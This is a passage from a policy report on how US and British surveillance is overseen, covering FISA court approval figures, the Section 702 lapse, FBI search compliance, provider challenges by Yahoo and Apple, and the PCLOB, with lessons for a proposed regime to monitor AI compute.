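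Walton replied that the approval rate of more than 99 percent counted only final applications, after the government had fixed or dropped many of the weak ones. In a second letter that October, Walton (2013) gave the first measurement, reporting that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters submitted from July through September. Walton believed those months were typical but acknowledged that deciding which changes were substantial, and whether the court had caused them, could be a judgment call. Those months also came just after Snowden's leaks, when the judges had more reason than usual to look strict.

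A 2015 law required the Administrative Office to publish yearly figures, and its count includes changes to the drafts. If the government drops a draft after learning that the judge won't approve it, the count treats that as a refusal. The Justice Department's own yearly totals still cover only final applications. In an April letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave the 2025 results both ways. Counting final applications, the court approved some surveillance in all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, and modified eight of the orders. The fuller count gives a different impression:

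| Year | Applications | Approved as proposed | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

The court changed or refused about 21 percent of the applications it decided in 2016, 26 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. The 2024 figure excludes one application that was still undecided at the end of that year. The figures for 2024 and 2025 cover only electronic surveillance and physical searches, while the 2016 figure includes other requests, such as demands for business records.

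The increase in 2025 may mean that the judges became stricter or that the government's drafts got worse. The 2024 law may also have contributed by requiring the court to appoint lawyers to review applications and the government to include more information in them.

The fuller count is still a rough measure. It counts an application as changed whether the judge cut a suspect's home from a search or only asked for an extra report. It leaves out cases in which the government supplied more facts after the court's questions but the order stayed the same, so in that respect it understates the judges' influence. It may also miss the FBI technique that the court refused in January 2025. The only application left over from 2024 was for electronic surveillance, and the court's 2025 decision on it is not in that year's totals. If that was the FBI's request, the refusal does not appear in either year's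 results.

Judges reject ordinary criminal wiretaps even less often. Walton pointed out that they rejected only five of 13,593 applications from 2008 through 2012. A high approval rate is therefore normal when professional lawyers prepare requests for a judge who applies a known standard, and secrecy is not needed to explain it. However, a criminal wiretap often leads to a trial, where a defense lawyer can challenge it. In 2025, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it would use FISA information, so for almost everyone else, no court reviewed the surveillance again after the judge's initial review.

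The figures are good evidence that the judges read applications closely and make the government improve them, but not that the applications are accurate, because the judges get their facts from the government. Four judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and the official statistics count all four applications as approvals. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the four applications contained 17 significant errors or omissions, and the department later conceded that the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

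Congress responded to such failures in the 2024 law. Applications must now include information that could clear the target, and those that rely on material from political sources must identify the source and corroborate the material. The same judge must generally hear each request to extend surveillance of an American, so that the judge can compare the government's new account with its first. These rules should help, but they still depend on officials to disclose what they know.

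The approval rate for program certifications means very little. The court issued only one order on them in 2023, two in 2024 and three in 2025, and the single refusal in 2025 became an approval within seven weeks. The changes the judge demanded, and their effect on hundreds of thousands of targeting decisions, are a better test of the court's oversight.

### The repeal of Section 702

Congress always gave Section 702 an end date so that it would have to reconsider the program, and the last one was June 12, 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that the president complicated the renewal by choosing Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies, after which Democrats opposed an extension.

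Surveillance under the program did not stop when Congress let Section 702 lapse. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that, under the 2008 law's transition rules, any order, authorization or directive stays in effect until its own expiration date. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved a one-year authorization in March 2026, though that ruling was still unpublished when the section lapsed. If they are right, collection can continue until March 2027, nine months after the lapse.

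Providers wondered whether they still had to obey existing directives. The transition rules keep those directives binding and preserve the protection from lawsuits that Section 702 gave to companies that comply. The court can still hear a company's challenge, order it to cooperate and hold it in contempt. When a temporary law that preceded Section 702 expired in 2008, it had similar transition rules, and the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under that law.

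The same repeal removed some protections for Americans. It covered all of Title VII of FISA, including the section that required an individual order before an agency could collect communications overseas from an American abroad. The court received 35 applications under that section in 2024. An executive order still requires the Attorney General's approval in such cases, but a president can change that order without Congress.

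Once the March authorization runs out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. Individual orders could not replace the program, because the court handled 257 applications for surveillance and searches last year, while Section 702 had nearly 350,000 targets, many of whom would not qualify as agents of a foreign power. Six days before the repeal, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other methods of collection and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. That approach could leave some of the surveillance without court approval, even though the end date was meant to make Congress review the program.

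Congress has several bills to choose from. One would restore Section 702 unchanged. Another would require a warrant before officials search the collected messages for an American, and would narrow the definition of a provider. The FBI searched with 7,413 terms linked to Americans in the year to November 2025, about a third more than the year before but down from 57,094 two years earlier. Supporters of restoring the law unchanged can argue that the two-year drop proves the 2024 rules are working. Opponents can point to the recent rise and to the lack of advance approval by a judge for those searches.

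In November the intelligence director, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on November 18 it was still undecided whether the renewal would go into the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes the defense bill as a way to extend the program before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably reform it takes over.

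## How the US court learns of breaches and what it does about them

The FISC has no inspectors to check what an agency does after a judge approves surveillance. It learns of most breaches because the government reports them. The Justice Department has told the court about hundreds of thousands of improper searches, even some that were very embarrassing to the FBI, though some of those reports came years after the searches began.

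### Rule 13 and its limits

Rule 13 of the FISC's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) requires the government to tell the judge immediately, in writing, if it discovers that it misstated or left out a material fact in a submission, a duty that already appeared in the FISC's 2006 rules. It must do the same if it learns that an agency used an approval in a way that broke the court's terms or the law. Each notice must describe what happened, what the government has changed or plans to change, and what it proposes to do with any information it obtained as a result. British agencies have a similar duty to report errors.

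The duty begins only when the government discovers a problem, so an agency that never checks its own work has nothing to report. Rule 13 sets no penalty for a late notice. The court's rules also don't define a "material" fact, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*. FBI policy treats a fact as material if it is relevant to probable cause, and in practice the people who want the surveillance decide whether an unfavorable fact is relevant.

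Judges have a few other ways to get information. After a physical search, the government must certify within 90 days that it followed the order, or explain how it didn't. A judge can also order the government to supply any information needed to decide a pending case, but has to know enough to ask for it.

### One report, from a field office to the court

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) follows one breach from start to finish. The breach involved a filter that the FBI had used in one of its databases since 2014. After running a search, analysts could pick a person from a list, and the filter showed them that person's messages.

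In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers reviewing an FBI field office noticed the filter and asked whether each use counted as a new search. By then, a search for an American required a written reason, approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and a record. The filter required no reason or approval and kept no record. In February 2025, the lawyers decided that each use was a search. They notified the court and told the FBI to turn the filter off, which it did that month. In its March opinion, the court noted that the government had promised to explain how the filter would comply with the rules if the FBI turned it back on. The FBI then rebuilt the filter to record each use and prompt users for the required information, the Justice Department approved the new version, and the court received another notice.

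The system worked, but the Justice Department took about six months to decide whether it had found a breach, so the requirement to report "immediately" had little effect. Nobody can count the searches that analysts made through the filter in the previous decade. PCLOB staff think the harm was probably small, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already returned. The department found no sign that anyone had used the filter for improper searches, but without records it had little to examine.

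### The Carter Page applications

The FBI watched Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, from October 2016 to September 2017. The government's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020) dates its first Rule 13 letter about omissions in the surveillance applications to July 12, 2018, almost ten months after the surveillance ended. Justice Department lawyers found those omissions while the department's inspector general was investigating the case.

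The inspector general's report of December 2019 prompted a court order eight days later. In January 2020 the FISC (2020) required the government to explain why the law allowed it to keep the information it had collected, and to justify any plan to use or disclose it. The court could restrict what happened to the information, but it was more than two years too late to prevent the surveillance. In March 2020 the inspector general issued a memorandum about widespread non-compliance at the FBI, so the Page case may have been unusual mainly in how closely someone had examined it.

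The missing facts were in the FBI's files, so finding them required someone outside the FBI who could read those files.

### The long dispute over FBI searches

The FBI's searches of stored messages caused a longer dispute. Under the standard the government described to the court, a search must have a proper purpose, aim to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and have a reasonable chance of finding it. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI had broken this standard so often that its rules, as it applied them, did not satisfy FISA or the Fourth Amendment.

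According to the FISC's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021), the court then wanted FBI staff to write down why a search for an American met the standard before they read the messages it returned. The government appealed, won only in part, and adopted the requirement in 2019. But the FBI implemented it mainly by giving staff a menu of ready-made reasons, and the court doubted that choosing from it made them think about the particular search.

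In December 2019 the court saw "widespread violations" but accepted the FBI's rules because the Bureau had only just started to record its reasons for searches. In November 2020 it learned that the problem was worse than it had believed, but it accepted the rules again because the pandemic had limited the government's audits and most of the searches had taken place before the new training. Each decision was reasonable, but together they let improper searches continue for years after the court first ruled against them.

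By September 2021 the court had identified a deeper cause: the FBI and the Justice Department disagreed about what the standard meant. From at least late 2016 until early 2020, part of the FBI routinely searched for people named in homicide reports, including victims, relatives and witnesses. The FBI argued that a search for a murder victim was likely to return evidence of a crime because the person had been murdered. In June 2020 the FBI also searched for 133 people arrested in connection with protests and civil unrest. The Justice Department considered all these searches improper, and the judge agreed. The court received the notices in April and May 2021, more than four years after the homicide searches began.

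Most of those searches were of data the FBI had collected under other parts of FISA, including individual orders, rather than Section 702. Requiring a judge to approve surveillance of a target therefore doesn't prevent an agent from later searching the results for people unrelated to the case.

The court noticed another problem in the government's statistics. It had required the government to report every quarter how many searches for Americans were solely for evidence of a crime. For March through May 2021, the government reported more than two million searches for known or presumed Americans and said that none were solely for evidence of a crime. The judge wrote that this "strains credulity", because the FBI is a law enforcement agency as well as an intelligence agency. The FBI's software classified every search as being for foreign intelligence unless the user changed the setting.

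That default also weakened a 2018 law that requires the FBI to get the court's approval before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI had never asked for this approval, even though the government had reported cases in which it should have. PCLOB later reported that almost all of the FBI's searches for Americans in the first half of 2021 came from a few very large batches that one employee ran to look for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat. The reported zero may therefore be less absurd than it looked, but the default was still bad.

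The court gave the government two months to submit clearer rules and explain how it would make the FBI follow them. It let the searches continue but warned that continued failure could prevent it from approving the FBI's procedures. The Justice Department had told the court informally that future notices would leave out any disagreement by the FBI, the part of the notices that had alerted the judge to the dispute.

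The court's next yearly ruling, in April 2022, remained secret until May 2023. The ruling described about 278,000 improper uses of the Section 702 database, according to McBrien's *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (2023). These included searches for crime victims and a batch search for 19,000 donors to a losing congressional candidate. The court still found that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau was then applying them, satisfied the law, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*.

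Another ruling, in April 2023, described improper searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), treats these cases as continued abuse but acknowledges that the court also noted progress.

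### Why the FBI now searches less

The FBI's most useful changes were to its software and approvals. Until the summer of 2021, its main search system included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI then required users to opt in, and searches for Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. One employee's huge batches of searches account for much of that drop, so the figures overstate the effect of the new setting.

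The evidence for requiring approval of batch searches is better. From 2019 to 2021, Justice Department auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches that had been run in batches. The FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more search terms in June 2021, and for all batches in September 2023. Since then, auditors have found only a few improper searches in batches.

The 2024 law made many of these changes permanent. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance. An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each check the search afterwards.

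| Year | FBI search terms linked to Americans | Sensitive searches | Searches in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | not available | not available |
| 2023 | 57,094 | not available | not available |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 227 | 673 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 839 | 3,486 |

Sensitive searches, which involve politicians, journalists, religious figures or their organizations, more than tripled in 2025. That increase deserves more attention than the overall rise of a third. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied why, but that it probably had greater operational need and that its staff had become more familiar with the rules.

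Some of the overall fall in searches since 2023 may reflect caution rather than better judgment. The Justice Department suggested that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline were discouraging agents from running legitimate searches. It had also heard that some agents were reading stored messages by hand instead of searching them. If that is common, the number of searches has fallen more than the intrusion on privacy has.

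It is hard to say how much of the change the court caused. Its rulings from 2018 to 2020 pressured the FBI, but the FBI also needed Congress to renew Section 702, and the 2024 law went further than anything the court had demanded.

Ending a practice is simpler than policing it. The NSA once collected messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from the target. This "abouts" collection was one form of "upstream" surveillance, which takes messages as they cross the internet's main cables. The NSA stopped it in 2017. Congress banned it in 2018 but left a way to restart it, then removed that option in 2024. The government told PCLOB that the practice had not resumed.

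### What the compliance rates measure

According to PCLOB's April 2026 report, which its staff wrote and its board never voted on, 98.66 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules from April 2024 to April 2025. If the FBI ran about as many searches in that period as in 2024, roughly 75 broke the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped.

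Older error rates are a poor comparison for the current one. Auditors used to sample 20 to 30 field offices, typically looking at 90 days of searches, and reached some small offices only once every four years. One analyst who misunderstood the rules raised the FBI's error rate for December 2023 through May 2024 from 1.61 percent to 5.29 percent. If one term in a batch is improper, auditors count the whole batch as improper, and they count typing mistakes too. The current rate is more reliable because it comes from a check of every search that the FBI identifies as being for an American.

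But the rate omits searches the FBI does not identify. For about ten of the twelve months it covers, the database filter still worked but kept no records, so auditors could not have counted the searches analysts made with it.

The latest dispute is also about filters. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026) relays a WIRED report that in March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records. The court nevertheless approved Section 702 surveillance for another year. The ruling is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerns the FBI's old filter or others. In November EPIC sued to obtain it, citing "major compliance problems". In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration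 of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

Both sides may be right. There is strong evidence that the FBI now follows the rules in nearly all the searches it records. If WIRED's account is accurate, the remaining problem is searches that agencies did not record. Auditors calculate the compliance rate from the agencies' records, so it would not include those searches.

### What compute monitoring would have to build

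Self-reporting of surveillance breaches worked when officials left records, auditors read them, careless staff faced consequences and a judge could withhold approval. A system for monitoring compute would start with few of these conditions in place.

The regulator would need a log of which officials looked at a company's reports, when, and why. Companies' own records of chip use would not help with this. The regulator should also decide what counts as a search before it builds its database, because adding controls later is difficult. ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to add near-real-time compliance monitoring within a year. When PCLOB asked how the 2021 opt-in change had affected searches for foreigners, the FBI could not reconstruct the data because it had shut down an important system and lost staff.

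Auditing would require few staff. The FBI has seven auditors who review all its searches of Section 702 data for Americans every week, and a compute regulator would hold reports on far fewer people and companies. Independence would be harder to arrange. The Justice Department could overrule the FBI about murder victims because its lawyers did not work for the Bureau, even though the Bureau is part of the department. The Commerce Department's inspector general could do something similar for BIS, but would need a standing duty to check the logs, beyond occasional audits.

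A compute regulator would need penalties for internal misuse as well as leaks. At the FBI, repeated careless searches within 24 months can lead to retraining, loss of access or reassignment, and the supervisor who approved a search can also face consequences. Suspected deliberate misuse leads to immediate loss of access and an investigation. A compute regulator could copy these graduated penalties, but it should protect staff who make honest mistakes. Otherwise, they might avoid opening a report that would have revealed an undeclared training run.

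The largest gap is that no court regularly approves what BIS collects, so a Commerce official who discovered a breach would have no judge to tell. Congress could require a judge to approve the regulator's rules each year, with the approval lapsing unless renewed. Reporting would then have consequences, because the judge would see the past year's incidents before deciding whether to renew.

The judge's power would work best when applied to specific rules or practices. When the surveillance court refused the NSA's and CIA's drug-trafficking rules over specific faults, the agencies fixed them within weeks. The court also demanded quarterly statistics and random samples of searches, with the reasons for them and their results. The FBI, by contrast, faced years of warnings while its searches continued. The comparison is not entirely fair, because agencies can rewrite rules faster than they can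 retrain thousands of agents. But a judge who could have suspended only the FBI's batch searches would have had a more believable threat.

A cloud provider that received an improper demand for data could complain at once. But the provider would not know if an official later searched its reports on behalf of a competitor, so the regulator's internal logs would still be needed.

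## When companies challenge surveillance demands in court

When an intelligence agency collects someone's messages through an American company, the company is often the only party outside the government that knows. The person being monitored can't object, and the government must notify them only if it uses the results against them in a legal proceeding. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that the government had monitored them or was about to. The justices noted that a provider could still contest a directive. Companies therefore have to decide whether to spend their own money defending the privacy of people who don't know they are being monitored.

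### What a company can do about a directive

Section 702 has been repealed, but its rules still cover directives issued before the repeal. Under those rules, a company can ask the FISC to change or cancel a directive. A judge has five days to dismiss a frivolous petition and normally another 30 to decide a serious one. The judge can change or cancel the directive only if it doesn't meet the statute's requirements or is otherwise unlawful.

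A company can also refuse to comply and wait for the government to seek a court order compelling it. Disobeying that order can lead to fines for contempt. Either side can appeal.

Complying with a surveillance demand is easier than challenging it in court. The government pays the company for its help, and the company is immune from customers' lawsuits over it. Without that immunity, the Congressional Research Service notes, customers can sue a provider that improperly discloses their messages. Doubts about immunity can therefore give a company a reason to go to court, as they did for Yahoo.

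### Yahoo, 2007 to 2008

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government issue directives ordering companies, without a warrant, to help monitor people it reasonably believed were abroad. Officials met Yahoo's lawyers before sending any directives, according to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), a sworn account by a Justice Department official. Yahoo received the directives on November 8 and refused them the same day.

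Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, gave several reasons. Warrantless surveillance could include the messages of Americans who were abroad or wrote to people abroad. The FISC would review only part of the government's certification, and only for clear error, and it might not finish until after the surveillance had started. Foreign intelligence also had to be a significant purpose of the collection, but it didn't have to be the main one.

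Zwillinger's last objection was that complying could expose Yahoo to lawsuits. The law would expire in February 2008, and its protection from lawsuits might expire with it, but a directive could last a year. Customers were already suing phone companies over earlier warrantless surveillance. Even if Yahoo lost its challenge, a court order would protect it, so it had less to lose by going to court than a company whose immunity was certain.

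On November 21, the government asked the FISC to compel Yahoo to comply. The court did so on April 25, 2008, in a 98-page opinion, *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc. Pursuant to Section 105B*, which the public could not read until years later. Zwillinger saw a redacted copy at the Justice Department four days after the ruling, but was not allowed to take notes on page 70, which described the help Yahoo would have to give. Yahoo received a copy on May 5 and was told by letter to say that day whether it would comply. It replied on May 6 that it would wait for the court to rule on its request to suspend the order during an appeal.

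The US Department of Justice responded with the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (released in 2014). It asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo had not begun to comply within 24 hours. Yahoo's lawyers calculated in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that this would have cost more than $25 million in the first month and more than $400 million in the second. The NZ Herald reported that the total would have equaled Yahoo's 2008 revenue, about $7.2 billion, by the end of the twelfth week.

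*US threatened Yahoo with huge fine over surveillance* (Lever, 2014) reports that the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo began complying on May 12, so it never paid a fine. The Justice Department later defended the motion by pointing out that Yahoo had already lost in court and was refusing to obey an order. That is a good legal answer, but the surveillance then ran for more than three months before the Court of Review decided whether it was lawful.

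On August 22 the Court of Review ruled against Yahoo. It held that the government needs no warrant to collect foreign intelligence from foreign powers or their agents when it reasonably believes they are abroad, and that the program's safeguards made the surveillance reasonable.

Yahoo did win on standing, the right to bring a claim. The government had argued that a company could not rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The judges disagreed, according to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, *In re Directives*, because the law let a provider challenge a directive's legality without limiting the grounds, and because helping with surveillance itself burdened Yahoo. ZwillGen argues that if the government had won this point, nobody could have challenged such surveillance until prosecutors used the results against a defendant.

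Yahoo had to argue its appeal without seeing much of the evidence. The government gave the judges a secret appendix that was longer than the file both sides shared, and Yahoo's lawyers first saw it in August 2014. The appendix contained a January 2008 ruling in which the FISC had reviewed the program's procedures under a very lenient standard. The government also assured the Court of Review that it kept no database of incidentally collected information about Americans. The judges accepted this, noting "no evidence to the contrary", although Yahoo had no way to look for such evidence.

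The Court of Review published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that omitted Yahoo's name. The Intercept (2014) cites a Washington Post report that the government used the decision to press other companies to comply. Yahoo's defeat may therefore have made it harder for others to refuse, although most could not have known which company had brought the challenge or what evidence it had lacked.

The government told Yahoo's lawyers that they would have to wait 25 years to discuss the case, but Edward Snowden's leaks shortened the wait. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*, Yahoo asked the FISC in June 2013 to publish the records. The government soon agreed to release the company's name. Yahoo published more than 1,500 pages in September 2014, and the court unsealed the last batch in April 2016. Yahoo spent nearly three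 years getting the records released, compared with nine months contesting the surveillance.

### The provider that won, and the law that followed

In 2022 a company whose name is still secret challenged a Section 702 directive on the narrower ground that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" for some of the services the government wanted help with. Only such providers had to obey directives. The term then covered phone companies, email and messaging services, remote storage and computing services, and other communication providers with access to people's messages.

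According to the *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion*, the FISC found that the petition raised serious legal questions and gave it a full review. The judge then agreed with the company, finding that it was not acting as a communication service and had no access to the messages, and changed the directive accordingly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Three judges of the Court of Review upheld that decision in 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* made both rulings public that August, with the company and its services blacked out.

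The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, says the New York Times reported that the case was about data centers for cloud computing. If so, a company that rents out compute has already won a case against the US government in a secret court.

Congress undid this victory in April 2024 by adopting the broader definition, based on access to communications equipment. The Brennan Center says the administration chose such broad wording because naming data centers would have revealed classified information about the case. More than 20 civil liberties groups warned that the government could now "compel almost any US business" to help the NSA, according to EPIC's *Wired* (2024).

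The Senate Intelligence Committee tried to reassure critics in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024). It said Congress intended the new definition to cover only the type of company in the court case, and that very few such companies existed. The Justice Department also promised to report to Congress every six months on how it used the definition. But the committee published the statement twelve days after the law took effect, and a future administration could argue that the law's wording matters more than the statement.

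The committee later drafted an amendment that would have written the limit into law. The text, which the advocacy group Restore the Fourth reproduced, would have required the government to send each directive it issued under the wider definition to the FISC within seven days. The court could then have canceled the directive without waiting for the company to complain. Congress left the amendment out of that year's defense bill.

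Congress is entitled to change a law when it dislikes how a court has read it. The challenge still forced the government to ask Congress for a power it had tried to use without clear authority. But the public could not judge whether the new definition was broader than necessary, because the government would not say what kind of company had won.

### Apple and the British Home Office

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the Home Office, the interior ministry, issue a "technical capability notice" with a judge's approval. The notice requires a company to build or keep the means to give the authorities data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had sent one to Apple in January, demanding access to encrypted files that users around the world stored on iCloud. Apple then withdrew from Britain its Advanced Data Protection feature, which encrypts iCloud files so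 that even Apple can't read them. Apple did not give a reason, and The Record noted that if a notice was the reason, the company could not legally have said so.

Apple took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court for complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the case secret, and then not even to list the hearing. The judges refused to hide the hearing, which they said would have been "a truly extraordinary step" (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). They held it in private on March 14 so that the government could make its argument without revealing what it wanted to protect. News organizations and campaigners could not attend, so the tribunal asked its own independent lawyer to present their arguments.

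On April 7 the judges rejected the Home Office's request. By law, they had to accept the government's view of the danger to national security unless it was irrational or had some other legal flaw. Even so, they did not accept that revealing the parties' names and the basic subject of the case would do harm. They gave their detailed reasons in a private judgment and did not confirm whether the notice existed.

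Secrecy also limited what US officials and lawmakers could learn about the notice. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that she had not known about the matter before the press reported it, although the notice could have exposed Americans' data. Five members of Congress asked the tribunal to let Apple discuss the notice with them. The judges replied that they had no power to do so and suggested asking the Home Secretary.

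The tribunal planned to hear the main legal arguments in public using "assumed facts", which the lawyers would treat as true without either side confirming them. This allows a public hearing about a secret order, but outsiders still don't know which of the assumed facts are true. Computer Weekly reported that the assumed facts covered all iCloud data, not only the files under Advanced Data Protection. The tribunal refused to let WhatsApp join the case.

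In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. That autumn, Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reported a new notice aimed at British users' data. The change from worldwide to British data was probably due more to US pressure than to the lawsuit, because the tribunal had ruled only on secrecy. Few companies could count on such help from a foreign government.

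The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first case, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data*. On August 4, the campaign group Liberty (2026) said the tribunal had notified it and fellow campaign group Privacy International of the complaint. The two groups have their own case against the notices, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* lists that case as open.

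The Home Office still doesn't have to say whether it holds any information about the first notice. In February 2026 the ICO, Britain's freedom of information regulator, upheld the department's refusal (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

### Why so few companies go to court

Yahoo's appeal led to only the second decision the Court of Review had ever issued, 30 years after Congress created it. In August 2013 a FISC judge wrote that no company had ever challenged an order for bulk phone records, although the law allowed it. Another provider, whose name was not disclosed, challenged Section 702 directives in 2014 and lost. Other cases may still be secret, but the public record contains very few challenges for a program with hundreds of thousands of targets.

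Companies have a financial and legal incentive to comply with surveillance demands. They get paid for cooperating and can't be sued for it, whereas resisting brings legal fees and possibly fines. A company usually can't tell customers that it is defending them, so it gains no business from doing so. Elizabeth Banker, who managed the case inside Yahoo, wrote that the company had expected no publicity for it.

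The right to sue may have an effect even when companies rarely use it. Government lawyers may write narrower directives knowing a company could contest them, and the two sides may settle objections in private, as officials tried to do with Yahoo in 2007. There are no public figures on how often either happens.

The outcomes suggest that a company is more likely to win by arguing that a statute doesn't cover it than by arguing that a whole program is unconstitutional. A judge can accept the narrower argument without ending the program. This lesson is tentative because so few cases are known, but it supports writing precise definitions into a compute law so that a company can hold the government to them.

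### Whether a cloud company would fight for its customers

A cloud company would often be the only party able to contest a secret demand for a customer's compute records, but it would have strong reasons not to. Large cloud companies sell services to the government, and those that ship advanced chips to data centers abroad may need export licenses from BIS. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models, so some of their cloud customers are competitors. A company in that position may not work very hard to keep a rival's training plans from the government.

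Cloud companies are more likely to resist demands that are expensive for them, which are not always the most intrusive ones. An order to install sensors or redesign a security system, like the notice to Apple, would cost money and might drive customers away. Handing over one customer's logs would cost almost nothing, even if the logs revealed much more.

Congress could make a challenge more realistic by giving providers explicit standing. Yahoo was able to rely on its customers' rights because of how the 2007 law was worded. A compute law should let a provider argue that a demand exceeds the statute, is arbitrary, or violates a customer's rights. If the demand came under export control law, Congress would also have to make an exception to the limits on suing BIS.

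The law should also pause a demand until a judge has ruled on the provider's challenge, unless the agency shows that waiting would be dangerous. A few weeks' delay in a quarterly report on training runs would do little harm, but a delay in finding an undeclared run could matter a great deal because the run might finish first. Any fines should be large enough to make a company obey a final order but should not force it to give up an appeal.

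A provider also needs a lawyer with a security clearance who can read the evidence. If the agency must withhold a document even from that lawyer, it should have to give a summary, which Yahoo did not get. Many compute demands would involve trade secrets but not intelligence sources. Courts already protect trade secrets in ordinary lawsuits by limiting who may read them.

Telling the customer about the demand would help most, because the customer has the strongest reason to object. But a customer hiding a training run could then move it or destroy the records. In such a case, a judge could allow secrecy for a fixed period, and the agency would have to justify any extension. This reason for secrecy wouldn't apply to a developer that already reports its training runs, so the agency should normally notify that developer.

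Some demands would still go unchallenged because the customer doesn't know about them and the provider doesn't care. A security-cleared advocate could contest those. The lawyer who spoke for the press and campaigners in Apple's case did part of this job, as do the outside lawyers the FISC sometimes appoints. A compute advocate would need more power than either, including the right to see demands without a judge's invitation, to challenge them and to appeal.

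The Senate committee's unsuccessful amendment offers a way to do this without sending every demand to court. It would have given the FISC ten days after receiving details of the planned collection to announce whether it would review a directive, and 30 more to finish the review. A compute regulator could send the first demand of each new type, such as the first for a customer's activity logs, to a judge and the advocate before any provider had to comply. More people would then see confidential business information, and the first demand of each type could be delayed by up to 40 days, but later demands of that type could go ahead without that delay.

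## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: advice without power to stop

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can look further than a company, which can contest only the demands it receives, or the surveillance court, which mostly sees what the government files. Its members and staff hold security clearances and can ask an agency for records without waiting for a case or complaint. But the board can't stop a program it thinks is illegal. It can only report its findings, and the president, Congress or a court must decide whether to act on them. Since January 2025, only one of its five seats has been filled.

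### What the board can see and do

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks wanted a board inside the executive branch to defend civil liberties as the government gained new powers. Congress created one in 2004 but put it in the White House, where the president could remove its members at will. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) recounts how badly this worked. The Bush administration made more than 200 revisions to the board's first annual report and deleted a passage on antiterrorism programs that intelligence officials thought might intrude on civil liberties. Board member Lanny Davis resigned in protest, then told Congress in July 2007 that the board could not be independent while the White House treated its members as staff.

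The next month Congress moved the board out of the White House. Under the 2007 law, the president appoints all five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party, and before choosing someone from the other party, the president must consult that party's leaders in Congress. A member whose term has ended may stay up to another year. The chair works full time and the other four part time. The board needs a quorum of three for much of its official work.

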